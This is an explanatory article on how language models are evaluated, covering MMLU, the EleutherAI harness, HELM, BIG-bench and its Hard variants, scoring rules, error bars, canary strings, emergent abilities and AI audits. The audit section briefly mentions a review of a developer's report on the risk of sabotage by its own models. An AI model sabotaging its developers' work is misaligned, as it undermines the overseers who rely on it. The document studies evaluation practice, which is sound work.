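# Open evaluation harnesses for language models, from BIG-bench and HELM to AI audits

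## Benchmarks, harnesses and audits

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies, researchers and governments judge these models largely by test scores. Since about 2020, much of this testing has used openly published software that gives many models the same questions and scores their answers by the same rule. Well-known examples are BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors; HELM, a test plan from Stanford University; and the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. Outsiders now also use such scores as evidence when they try to check what AI developers claim about the safety of their products.

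In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that introduced HELM, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) call a language model "a box that takes in text and generates text". The input text is the prompt, and the output text is the completion. The output is probabilistic, so the same prompt can produce different completions. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) set out formally in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. To write a sentence, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A tester can therefore read the completion, or look at the probabilities directly without generating one.

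### One question in a benchmark, a harness and a suite

In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) print a sample prompt for their test, now called MMLU. It includes the question "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?", with the options (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer is B, because the list includes both 25 and 100. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, which is one too few.

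MMLU is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Students collected its questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. The test portion has 14,079 questions in 57 subjects, with at least 100 in each, and the score is the share of correct answers. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its smaller versions did no better than chance.

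An evaluation harness is software that sends a benchmark's questions to a model, collects the answers and computes the scores. It also turns each question into the prompt that the model receives, a step Liang and colleagues call adaptation. Hendrycks and colleagues began each prompt with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". Their code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, took the most probable letter as the model's answer and counted it as correct if it matched the answer key.

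Another harness could let the model write freely and then search its reply for a letter. This is called generation scoring, while comparing probabilities is called log-likelihood scoring. A model that can work through "100 minus 25, plus 1" in writing might correctly answer a question it gets wrong when it must answer in a single token, so the two methods can produce different scores even with the same question and correct answer.

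In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, a study of 57 harnesses, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe benchmarks as the "what" of evaluation and harnesses as the "how". They treat the two as separate sources of failure: a sound scoring rule still gives unreliable results if the software running it is fragile, and well-built software cannot fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks run under one common procedure. HELM, for example, combines MMLU questions with tasks as different as judging whether a film review is favourable and summarising a news story, and gives every model prompts of the same form. The list question would count towards one of many scores there, and a reader could see whether a model that is good at exam questions is also good at summaries. The name "HELM" refers to both the suite and the software that runs it. The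 EleutherAI harness, by contrast, leaves users to decide which benchmarks matter. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain it, call it an "orchestration" library, meaning that it should run any benchmark on any model.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the change that prompting brought

Shared test suites are older than these harnesses. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Entrants ran their own systems on the test questions and uploaded the answers to a website, which returned an average score and a public leaderboard rank. By July 2019 the best score, 88.4, had passed the estimate for human non-experts, 87.1. In response, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the two hardest tasks, added six chosen from about 30 proposals, supplied a software toolkit and limited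 each entrant to six submissions a month. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the best systems were essentially at human level roughly a year after its release, so it lasted about as long as GLUE. By then, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field had come to treat the two suites as a general marker of progress in language understanding, although they contained only a small number of tasks, all in English.

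Having teams upload their answers suited the way people then built language systems. A team would fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on thousands of solved examples of one task and so changing its weights. Every team could start from the same training examples and choose its own method of producing answers, because the contest was between whole systems.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 without changing its weights. They put a few solved examples into the prompt, followed by the new question. This is a few-shot prompt; with one example it is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large, an earlier model from Google, and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned system. A single model could now attempt almost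 any test without retraining, which made broad testing far easier.

Prompting also made testing harder to standardise, because decisions that each team used to make when building its system became part of the test procedure. Brown and colleagues had to choose how many examples to show GPT-3, and where possible they tried several numbers on practice data and kept the best. They drew the examples at random and added a plain-language instruction for some tasks. On most multiple-choice tests they compared the options by probability per token, but on three datasets they used a different formula because it had done better on the practice data. GPT-3 was also too large for many of the servers that held private test answers, so most of the results on those tests came from the public development questions. Brown and colleagues documented all this, and none of it is improper. But a second laboratory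 that wanted a comparable number would have to copy all these decisions, and for many older benchmarks, as Biderman and colleagues point out, no official code existed for testing a prompted model.

Published scores soon became hard to compare. For HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending to a passage, some papers reported scores for fine-tuned models and others for prompted ones. Liang and colleagues found that the details of a few-shot prompt could move one model's score on one test from 30% to 80%. Earlier work had evaluated the average model on only 17.9% of the 16 core tests they selected for HELM, so many pairs of models had almost no tests in common.

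### How precise a score is

Suppose that everyone does agree on the procedure. A score is still only an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks the reader to imagine the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores would typically vary from draw to draw. For answers that are simply right or wrong it is

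SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the score.

If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. For the same score on 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, it is roughly 0.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so it runs from about 72% to 88% on the short test and from about 79.3% to 80.7% on the long one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

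Comparisons between models are noisier still. If a second model scores 84% on a different set of 100 questions, the standard error of the four-point gap is about 5.4 points, larger than the gap. If both models answered the same questions, an analyst can reduce this error by subtracting their results question by question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks, the error falls to about 3.8 points. That is still too large to show which model is better, though a four-point lead on 14,000 questions would be conclusive. The paired calculation requires item-level results (the record of each prompt, answer and mark), not just the two published averages.

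The formula treats questions as independent, but many are not. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error was about three times as large. The formula is also less reliable for small tests. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would put that model between about 84% and 100%. Tests for the strongest models are often this small or not much larger, because expert-written questions are expensive to produce.

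A standard error also covers only chance variation in which questions were drawn and, where answers vary, in the model's replies. If the prompt was badly chosen or the model saw the questions in training, a long test will give a precise but wrong score. Even so, every score should come with at least a standard error, yet only 22.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied quantify uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for these calculations and re-analyses one public leaderboard, where a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

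### From a score to an audit

An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, ending in a reasoned conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An audit uses both to give other people grounds for confidence. In these terms, a harness run is an evaluation that an auditor may use as evidence, but harness runs alone do not make an audit.

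Checks also differ in who runs them and what the tester can see. A developer testing its own model can see everything, including unreleased versions, but it also has every reason to want a good result. Biderman and colleagues write that evaluations are also "advertisements", and for a model that outsiders cannot use, the developer's figures are the only ones that exist.

Outside testers who work through public access have no such stake, and a shared harness is the tool they need. But they see only what any customer sees. Many companies' programming interfaces (APIs) do not return token probabilities, so a benchmark that relies on log-likelihood scoring cannot run as designed. The testers also pay for every query, and they cannot examine models a company uses only internally or watch how it decides a model is safe to release. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators were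 in this position at the end of 2025.

An audit with access to non-public information is meant to give an independent auditor an insider's view. The auditor might read internal documents, inspect training processes and interview staff, under terms that protect trade secrets. Few such audits exist. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also say that auditing in the full sense they propose does not yet exist. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in arguing for more auditing, but the distinctions they draw are sound whether or not one accepts that argument.

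MMLU illustrates the limits of what outsiders can check with public access. Suppose a developer claims a score of 80%. An outsider with a harness can rerun the 14,079 questions, get 79.8%, and conclude that the claim is accurate within the margin of error. But someone has to examine the developer's records to determine whether the questions were in the training data, or whether the developer tried ten prompts and published the best result. Neither check would show whether the developer follows its own safety policy.

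Shared harnesses could lower the cost of audits, depending on how much of an auditor's bill goes on running tests and how much on reading documents, interviewing staff and forming a judgement. They could also raise the minimum that a customer, journalist or regulator with no special access can safely rely on, since anyone can rerun a public test, although a developer can also train its model to pass one.

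## How the first shared harness turned questions into scores (2020–2021)

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server on Discord, where volunteers wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3. OpenAI offered access to that model but kept its weights private. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most of the volunteers were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The group wanted anyone to be able to study such a model, including its dangers.

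To find out whether their copy was as good as GPT-3, the volunteers had to give it the tests that Brown and colleagues had used. Biderman and colleagues describe two poor options that a team had at the time if it wanted to run many tests. It could rewrite each test from a published description, probably introducing small differences of method, or it could install and debug dozens of small software libraries. The volunteers instead wrote one program for all the tests. They opened its code repository on 28 August 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and archived the first numbered release, *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation* (Gao, Tow and colleagues, 2021), about a year later.

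In March 2021 EleutherAI released its first large models, GPT-Neo (EleutherAI, 2021). The biggest had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It scored 72.1% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, while Brown and colleagues had reported 75.6% for a GPT-3 of the same size. But EleutherAI warned in the GPT-Neo documentation, which Ecosyste.ms preserves, that some of the harness's results for GPT-2 and GPT-3 disagreed with the published ones, and that it did not yet know why. Some of the gap between the PIQA scores could therefore have come from the software.

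The harness also let outsiders investigate a closed product. OpenAI's service offered four models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and EleutherAI used their scores to guess their sizes. Curie got 77.9% on PIQA, and the GPT-3 paper gives 78.0% for the version with 6.7 billion parameters. Their scores differed by no more than two points on three other accuracy measures. The same comparison matched Davinci to the full model, which has 175 billion parameters. EleutherAI called this evidence only suggestive. That seems right, because it was comparing harness scores with scores from OpenAI's own code, although agreement on several tests at once is unlikely to be a coincidence.

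### From a task file to a score

In the harness, a task is a benchmark with instructions for presenting and scoring it. Contributors can write a task as a Python program, but most need only a short text file. EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, the current guide for contributors, includes a complete nine-line file for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The file names the dataset, which the harness downloads from the Hugging Face website, and the portion to use for testing. It also contains a prompt template with placeholders for the passage and the question, lists "no" and "yes" as the possible answers, and identifies the column that holds the correct one. It does not specify a metric because the harness uses accuracy for multiple-choice tasks by default.

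Suppose a passage describes bats as flying mammals and the question is whether bats are birds. The harness puts both into the template, so the prompt ends with "Answer:". For a few-shot prompt, it takes solved examples from a part of the dataset that the task's author set aside, or else from the training or validation questions. As a last resort, it uses other test questions, but never the one being tested.

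The harness then turns this item into two requests, one for the probability that "no" follows the prompt and one for the probability that "yes" does. It passes them to a model adapter, a piece of code that runs one kind of model. The adapter splits the text into tokens, runs the model and returns the natural logarithm of each probability, say −0.4 for "no" and −1.6 for "yes", which correspond to about 67% and 20%. "No" is more probable and matches the answer key, so the item earns one mark. After the last item, the scorer averages the marks and calculates their standard error.

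A stray space at the end of a prompt can affect the result. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, treat a word and the space before it as a single token, so a stray space would cause the text to be split in a way that was rare in the model's training data. The harness therefore attaches the space to the answer, and the guide warns contributors not to add their own.

### Three kinds of request

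The BoolQ example uses log-likelihood requests, which measure how probable a model finds a given answer y after a prompt x. The harness adds up the logarithms for the answer's tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of one answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The adapter feeds the model the prompt and the answer together. A single pass produces a prediction at every position, and the adapter selects those for the answer tokens. Scoring four long answer options can take four passes, but scoring the single letters A, B, C and D takes only one because the same prediction includes all four probabilities.

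A rolling log-likelihood request applies this sum to a whole document, with no question. Researchers use it to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and usually report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both assign a 1,000-byte document a total log-likelihood of −700. If one tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 250, the perplexities are e^3.5, or about 33, and e^2.8, or about 16. The second model's perplexity is about half the first's, even though both models assigned the document the same probability. The harness therefore also reports measures that don't depend on tokenization, such as bits per byte, which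 is 700/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 1.01, for both models.

When a document is longer than a model can take in at once, the harness cuts it into separate chunks. The first tokens of each chunk are harder to predict because they have little text before them. Overlapping the chunks would reduce this problem but could multiply the computing time, so Biderman and colleagues chose the faster method.

With a generation request, the model writes until it reaches a stopping point. The guide's example is GSM8K, a set of maths questions, where the model stops at a blank line and the harness compares its answer with the correct one. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but a correct answer can take many forms. If the key is "76" and the model writes "There are seventy-six numbers", a simple comparison marks it wrong. Biderman and colleagues call this the field's "Key Problem": the best tools for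 judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test.

Task files can include filters that search a reply for the answer, usually by looking for a pattern of characters. A filter written for the way one model words its answers can penalise another model that words them differently, in which case the score partly measures how well a model follows a format. Log-likelihood scoring avoids this problem and also works on weaker models that cannot yet write a usable answer, but answer length can distort its scores.

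### One question with four ways to score it

Suppose a test asks what happens to a puddle on a sunny day. The prompt contains only the question, and the harness measures the log-likelihood of each possible answer as a continuation. The figures below are invented.

| Answer | Bytes | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per byte | Log-likelihood without the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
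| It boils | 8 | −7.6 | −0.95 | −9.0 | 1.4 |
| It freezes | 10 | −9.0 | −0.90 | −10.5 | 1.5 |
| It evaporates into the air | 26 | −11.7 | −0.45 | −16.0 | 4.3 |
| It turns into a thin layer of salt on the ground | 48 | −28.8 | −0.60 | −30.0 | 1.2 |

On plain log-likelihood, the model gets the question wrong because it assigns "It boils" about 60 times the probability of the correct answer, "It evaporates into the air". Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. The correct answer here is more than three times as long as "It boils". If the harness divides each log-likelihood by the answer's length in bytes, the correct answer scores highest and the model gets the question right.

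Brown and colleagues mostly divided by the number of tokens. EleutherAI rejected this for the harness because the result again depends on the tokenizer. The correct answer would average −2.34 per token if a model split it into five tokens and −1.95 if it split it into six, even if the whole answer was equally probable in both cases.

The last column shows the formula that Brown and colleagues used on three datasets. It measures how much the question raises an answer's log-likelihood by subtracting the log-likelihood the answer has without the question. This formula also picks the correct answer here, but requires extra runs of the model.

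For multiple-choice tasks, the harness reports the plain result as "acc" and the per-byte result as "acc_norm". Dividing by length can overcorrect. If the model had given the salt answer −19.2, it would have won with −0.40 per byte, despite being about 1,800 times less probable under the model than the correct answer. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) shows that dividing by length often creates a bias towards longer answers on real benchmarks. The paper proposes a rule that combines the model's probabilities with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. This rule was less biased by length than either of the usual scores, and it needs no extra runs.

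When two scores are available, a developer can also publish whichever is higher. A comparison is fair only if everyone settles on the scoring rule before seeing the results.

### Why tasks and models have separate code

Someone can write a task without knowing which model will answer it, or an adapter without knowing what the test is about, as long as both use the same three kinds of request. Running M kinds of model on T tasks therefore takes M adapters and T task files, instead of the M × T scripts needed if each kind of model had its own script for each task.

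An older copy of the documentation for the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, in its Ecosyste.ms entry, lists more than 200 tasks. Testing five kinds of model on 200 tasks would take 1,000 separate scripts, but the harness's design would need only 200 task files and five adapters. A sixth kind of model would need one new adapter instead of 200 scripts, and a new benchmark would need one file instead of a script for each kind of model. In practice the harness reduces the amount of code even further, because one adapter can serve every model that runs on the same software library. The need to reduce this work grew as researchers began to compare models across very many datasets. *Catwalk* (Groeneveld, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) describes this shift and presents a similar framework from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

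The sum is somewhat optimistic because not every pair of adapter and task file works. An adapter for a service that doesn't return probabilities can answer only generation requests, so the BoolQ file above wouldn't work with it. Adapters and task files also need repair whenever an outside service or dataset changes. Zhao and colleagues found that the stage where harnesses connect to models, datasets and scoring tools produced the largest share of reported problems.

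When models are tested with shared code, an error in a task file affects every model's score on that task, while a fault on the model's side can lower that model's scores on everything. The second kind of fault affected EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. In its blog post announcing GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, EleutherAI said the model did worse than a smaller rival on standard tests. The group later explained that a bug in the code that merged the pieces of the model had damaged its performance. EleutherAI corrected the figures in its paper but still met people who believed the original ones.

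### What the maintainers learned

Biderman and colleagues drew on three years of such experience in "Lessons from the Trenches". Their main experiment shows how much the wording of a task can change a score. They tested five models on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. For ARC, they either gave only the question and scored the text of each answer, as Brown and colleagues had done, or listed the options in the prompt and scored the letters. For MMLU, they listed the options in both versions and scored either the letters or the answer text. None of the prompts included solved examples.

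| Model | ARC, answer text | ARC, letters | MMLU, answer text | MMLU, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% | 39.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% | 59.7% | 67.1% |

On ARC, switching to letters raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14, to about the level of guessing. This is probably because weaker models cannot reliably connect a letter with the answer beside it, while stronger ones benefit from seeing all the options. After the GPT-NeoX-20B project, EleutherAI had reported that scoring the answer text on MMLU raised results as much as increasing a model's size from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. But in the 2024 experiment, the same change raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score by only three points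 and lowered Mistral-7B's by ten.

On MMLU, Mistral-7B led Llama-2-7B by 17 points when the models were scored on answer letters, but by less than 9 when they were scored on answer text. Confidence intervals cannot reveal this effect of the scoring method. A similar disagreement over procedure was behind the disputed scores of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023. The evidence comes from people promoting their own tool, but it is easy to check because they published the task files and the software version, and all the runs together took less than a day on eight graphics processors.

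Based on these results, Biderman and colleagues mainly advise researchers to rerun rival models themselves instead of copying scores from other papers, and to publish their code as well as their prompts, since the prompts printed in papers are often wrong or tidied up for human readers. They also recommend reading a small batch of answers before starting a full run, and publishing every model output so that others can rescore it without paying for the run again. These outputs may become the only record of a commercial model if the company withdraws it. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024, and Biderman and colleagues estimate that this made at least hundreds of studies impossible to reproduce.

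The harness supports some of this advice directly. It can save the answer to every item, and each task has a version number that its maintainers raise when a change affects scores. Researchers can then report exactly which test produced a result. Few have followed the advice to run each task with many differently worded prompts and report the whole range of scores, although BigScience, an international research collaboration, adapted the harness to do so. The harness also doesn't settle which prompt is fair when models were trained on different prompt formats. Using one prompt for all models can handicap some of them, and giving each model its own can change how hard the test is.

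The harness is now widely used. By September 2025 its code repository had 9,961 GitHub stars (user bookmarks), and other developers had made 2,670 copies of it, according to Ecosyste.ms. The package page for a recent version, EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12*, lists hundreds of papers that have used the harness and dozens of organisations that use it internally, including the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere. Those figures come from the maintainers and cover several years of use. Some benchmark creators now write the official version of their test as a task for the harness, so other researchers don't have to reconstruct it from a paper.

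## BIG-bench, a suite built by open call (2021–2022)

The EleutherAI harness made existing tests easier to run, but researchers still had to write new ones. In 2021 a group of researchers organised a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, to ask the whole field for help. The announcement, ICLR's *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, invited participants to submit test tasks instead of research papers. Each task was supposed to measure something "uniquely human" or especially hard for a large model. In return, teams at Google and OpenAI promised to run the whole collection on their best models, which ranged from tens of thousands of parameters to hundreds of billions. Contributors with no computing budget could therefore see how the largest models performed on their tasks.

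The result was the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, or BIG-bench. Its name refers to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. When the paper came out, the news site Synced counted 204 tasks, 444 authors and 132 institutions in *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench*. The version published in 2023 has 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The tasks include guessing a film title from a row of emojis, finding the single move that wins a chess game, and playing a role in a mock trial.

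### What contributors submitted

Contributors could choose between two formats. The simpler was a data file listing inputs and correct outputs, and the BIG-bench software compared the model's replies with those outputs. The other was a small Python program, which could make the same generation and log-likelihood requests as the EleutherAI harness. A data file is enough for a multiple-choice quiz, but a mock trial would seem to require a program, which can base each question on the model's last reply.

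Reviewers wanted new tasks, on varied topics and in varied languages, that current models could not fully solve. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions ten criteria, including that a task should make sense to humans and should not be "solvable by memorizing the internet". The organisers planned to keep accepting and peer-reviewing tasks after publication. Reviewers turned away tasks that models had already mastered, so low scores on BIG-bench partly reflect this selection.

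Developers collect training text from the web, so tasks posted online could end up in it. To prevent this, the organisers meant every task file to include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. Developers could search their training data for the string and drop any document that contained it. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes using the string to check models as well, since a model that can recite it has probably seen a document containing it. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own markers so that developers who filtered for it would exclude those benchmarks too.

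Filtering was voluntary, and it has not worked reliably. The forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that the string has turned up in GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and several of Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.5. That alone doesn't prove the models were trained on the tasks, because people also put the string in blog posts about testing. The evidence on GPT-4 is stronger. The blog note *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the model's base version reproduced large portions of the code for at least four of 19 tasks.

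Google chose to search for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the string. A commenter on the forum post, who claimed direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models, defended this method as stronger because it also catches pages that discuss a question without including the string. According to the post, however, Google can search only for benchmarks it has thought of. Each method catches documents that the other misses, so using both is sensible, and the commenter would also have preferred that.

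### Model size and human performance

The organisers tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and two Google model families, PaLM and BIG-G, in various sizes. Larger models generally did better, but the average score rose slowly. On multiple-choice tasks with three solved examples, BIG-G scored nearly 33% with a few million parameters and around 42% with more than a hundred billion. Larger models were also better calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assigned to answers were closer to how often those answers were right. According to Synced, social bias often increased with model size when the context was ambiguous, but could decrease when the context was narrow and clear.

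Human raters did the same tasks as the models and could search the internet. No model beat the best rater on any task, but *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) reports that the best models beat the average rater on 65% of tasks. On a set of multiple-choice questions about Hindu mythology, for example, the best model scored about 76%, compared with roughly 61% for the average rater, 100% for the best rater and 25% for guessing.

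Both human scores depend on the raters. The best score tends to rise as more people take the test, while the average falls if some of them hurry or don't know the subject. *Quantifying construct validity* describes the raters as relevant experts, but a score of 61% on a mythology quiz, with a search engine available, suggests that many were not specialists or did not look up the answers. A model could therefore beat the average rater with a fairly modest score.

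### Do abilities appear suddenly?

An average score that rises gradually with model size can hide tasks on which models fail until they reach a certain size and then succeed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called such abilities emergent and took many of its examples from BIG-bench. If abilities do appear this way, tests on small models cannot be used to predict them in larger ones, which is a serious problem if the ability is dangerous.

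Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. They start from the observation that a model's loss per token, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct token, tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

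The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss). If an answer has k tokens and the errors are independent, the probability of getting every token right is p^k, and the average number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p). The table gives an invented example for a five-token answer, in which the loss halves each time the model grows tenfold.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Each token correct | Whole answer correct | Average wrong tokens |
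|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The last column falls steadily, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and a reader might conclude that it had no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real answers are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

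They tested the idea on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size, but when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed changing, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first examined where other researchers had reported sudden jumps in performance on BIG-bench as models grew larger. The suite's tasks used 39 preferred metrics, but the jumps appeared under only four of them, and more than 92% appeared under two: exact match with the correct answer, and a right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade based on log-likelihood scoring. Both are ordinary ways to mark a test, so this finding would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use them. As a more direct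 check, the paper rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump in the multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. This check was possible only for LaMDA, because BIG-bench included its outputs and those of the other model families were not public.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already considered this kind of explanation. On three BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, the jumps remained under metrics that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) concludes that emergent abilities are real. It objects to the Brier score because the score also depends on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a test has four options per question and the correct answers are evenly distributed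 among them. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore show only that models are becoming less overconfident.

BIG-bench's results can also be used to test how surprising the jumps were. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, trained a small neural network on records from the suite, each giving a model's family and size, the task, the number of solved examples in the prompt and the score. On records held out of training, the network explained 94% of the variation in scores for tasks labelled emergent and 95% for the others. But the training data often included the same model on the same task with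 a different number of examples, so the network was mostly interpolating between known scores. When Ye and colleagues held out entire model families and tasks together, the overall figure fell to 86%, and the network predicted some jumps that did not happen.

The metric-based explanation is convincing for arithmetic, where the same outputs produce a jump or a smooth curve depending on how they are scored. It is weaker for multiple-choice tests, where the smoother metric may not measure the ability in question. The disagreement is also partly about definitions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail metric but improves steadily on a finer one. For someone who needs a correct sum, the rise from 2% to 61% in the table matters even if the loss falls smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still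 describes the suddenness as contested.

### Lite, Hard and Extra Hard

Running 204 tasks on every new model takes a lot of computing, so the organisers also defined BIG-bench Lite, a small fixed selection meant to represent the full suite. Ye and colleagues counted 42 subtasks in it and found no explanation of how the organisers chose them.

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a subset of BIG-bench chosen for difficulty, followed in 2022. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), BBH's creators removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores. They also removed tasks that didn't use multiple choice or exact match as the metric, and tasks on which the best model had beaten the average rater. This left 23 tasks. They took up to 250 questions from each subtask, 6,511 in total. In one task, people repeatedly swap objects and the model has to track who holds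 what.

Some of the difficulty came from the prompts. Models had failed these tasks when they had to answer directly, but did better when prompted to write out their reasoning first. By early 2025 leading models were scoring above 90%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI beats Deepseek by a surprisingly wide margin*. BBH had stayed difficult for a little over two years, roughly twice as long as GLUE.

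It remains useful for small models. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tests models with one or two billion parameters on six of its subtasks, and also reruns the evaluation behind the published BBH score of the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100, the public leaderboard had 34.89, the EleutherAI harness gave 34.98 and the researchers' own software gave 35.01. Different programs can agree closely when they follow the same written protocol.

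In February 2025 Google DeepMind released BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one testing a similar skill. The new tasks are on average six times as long, and there are 4,520 questions in total. Inspect Evals' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, the documentation for a version in the UK AI Security Institute's open harness, also describes a mini set with 20 questions from each task. The mini set needs about a tenth of the computing, but for a model that gets half the questions right, it raises the standard error from about 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

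The best model at launch, from OpenAI, scored 54.2% by the ordinary mean across tasks and 44.8% by an adjusted harmonic mean, which penalises uneven performance. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary mean of 50% but a harmonic mean of 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18%. BBEH scores from different sources are therefore comparable only if they use the same average.

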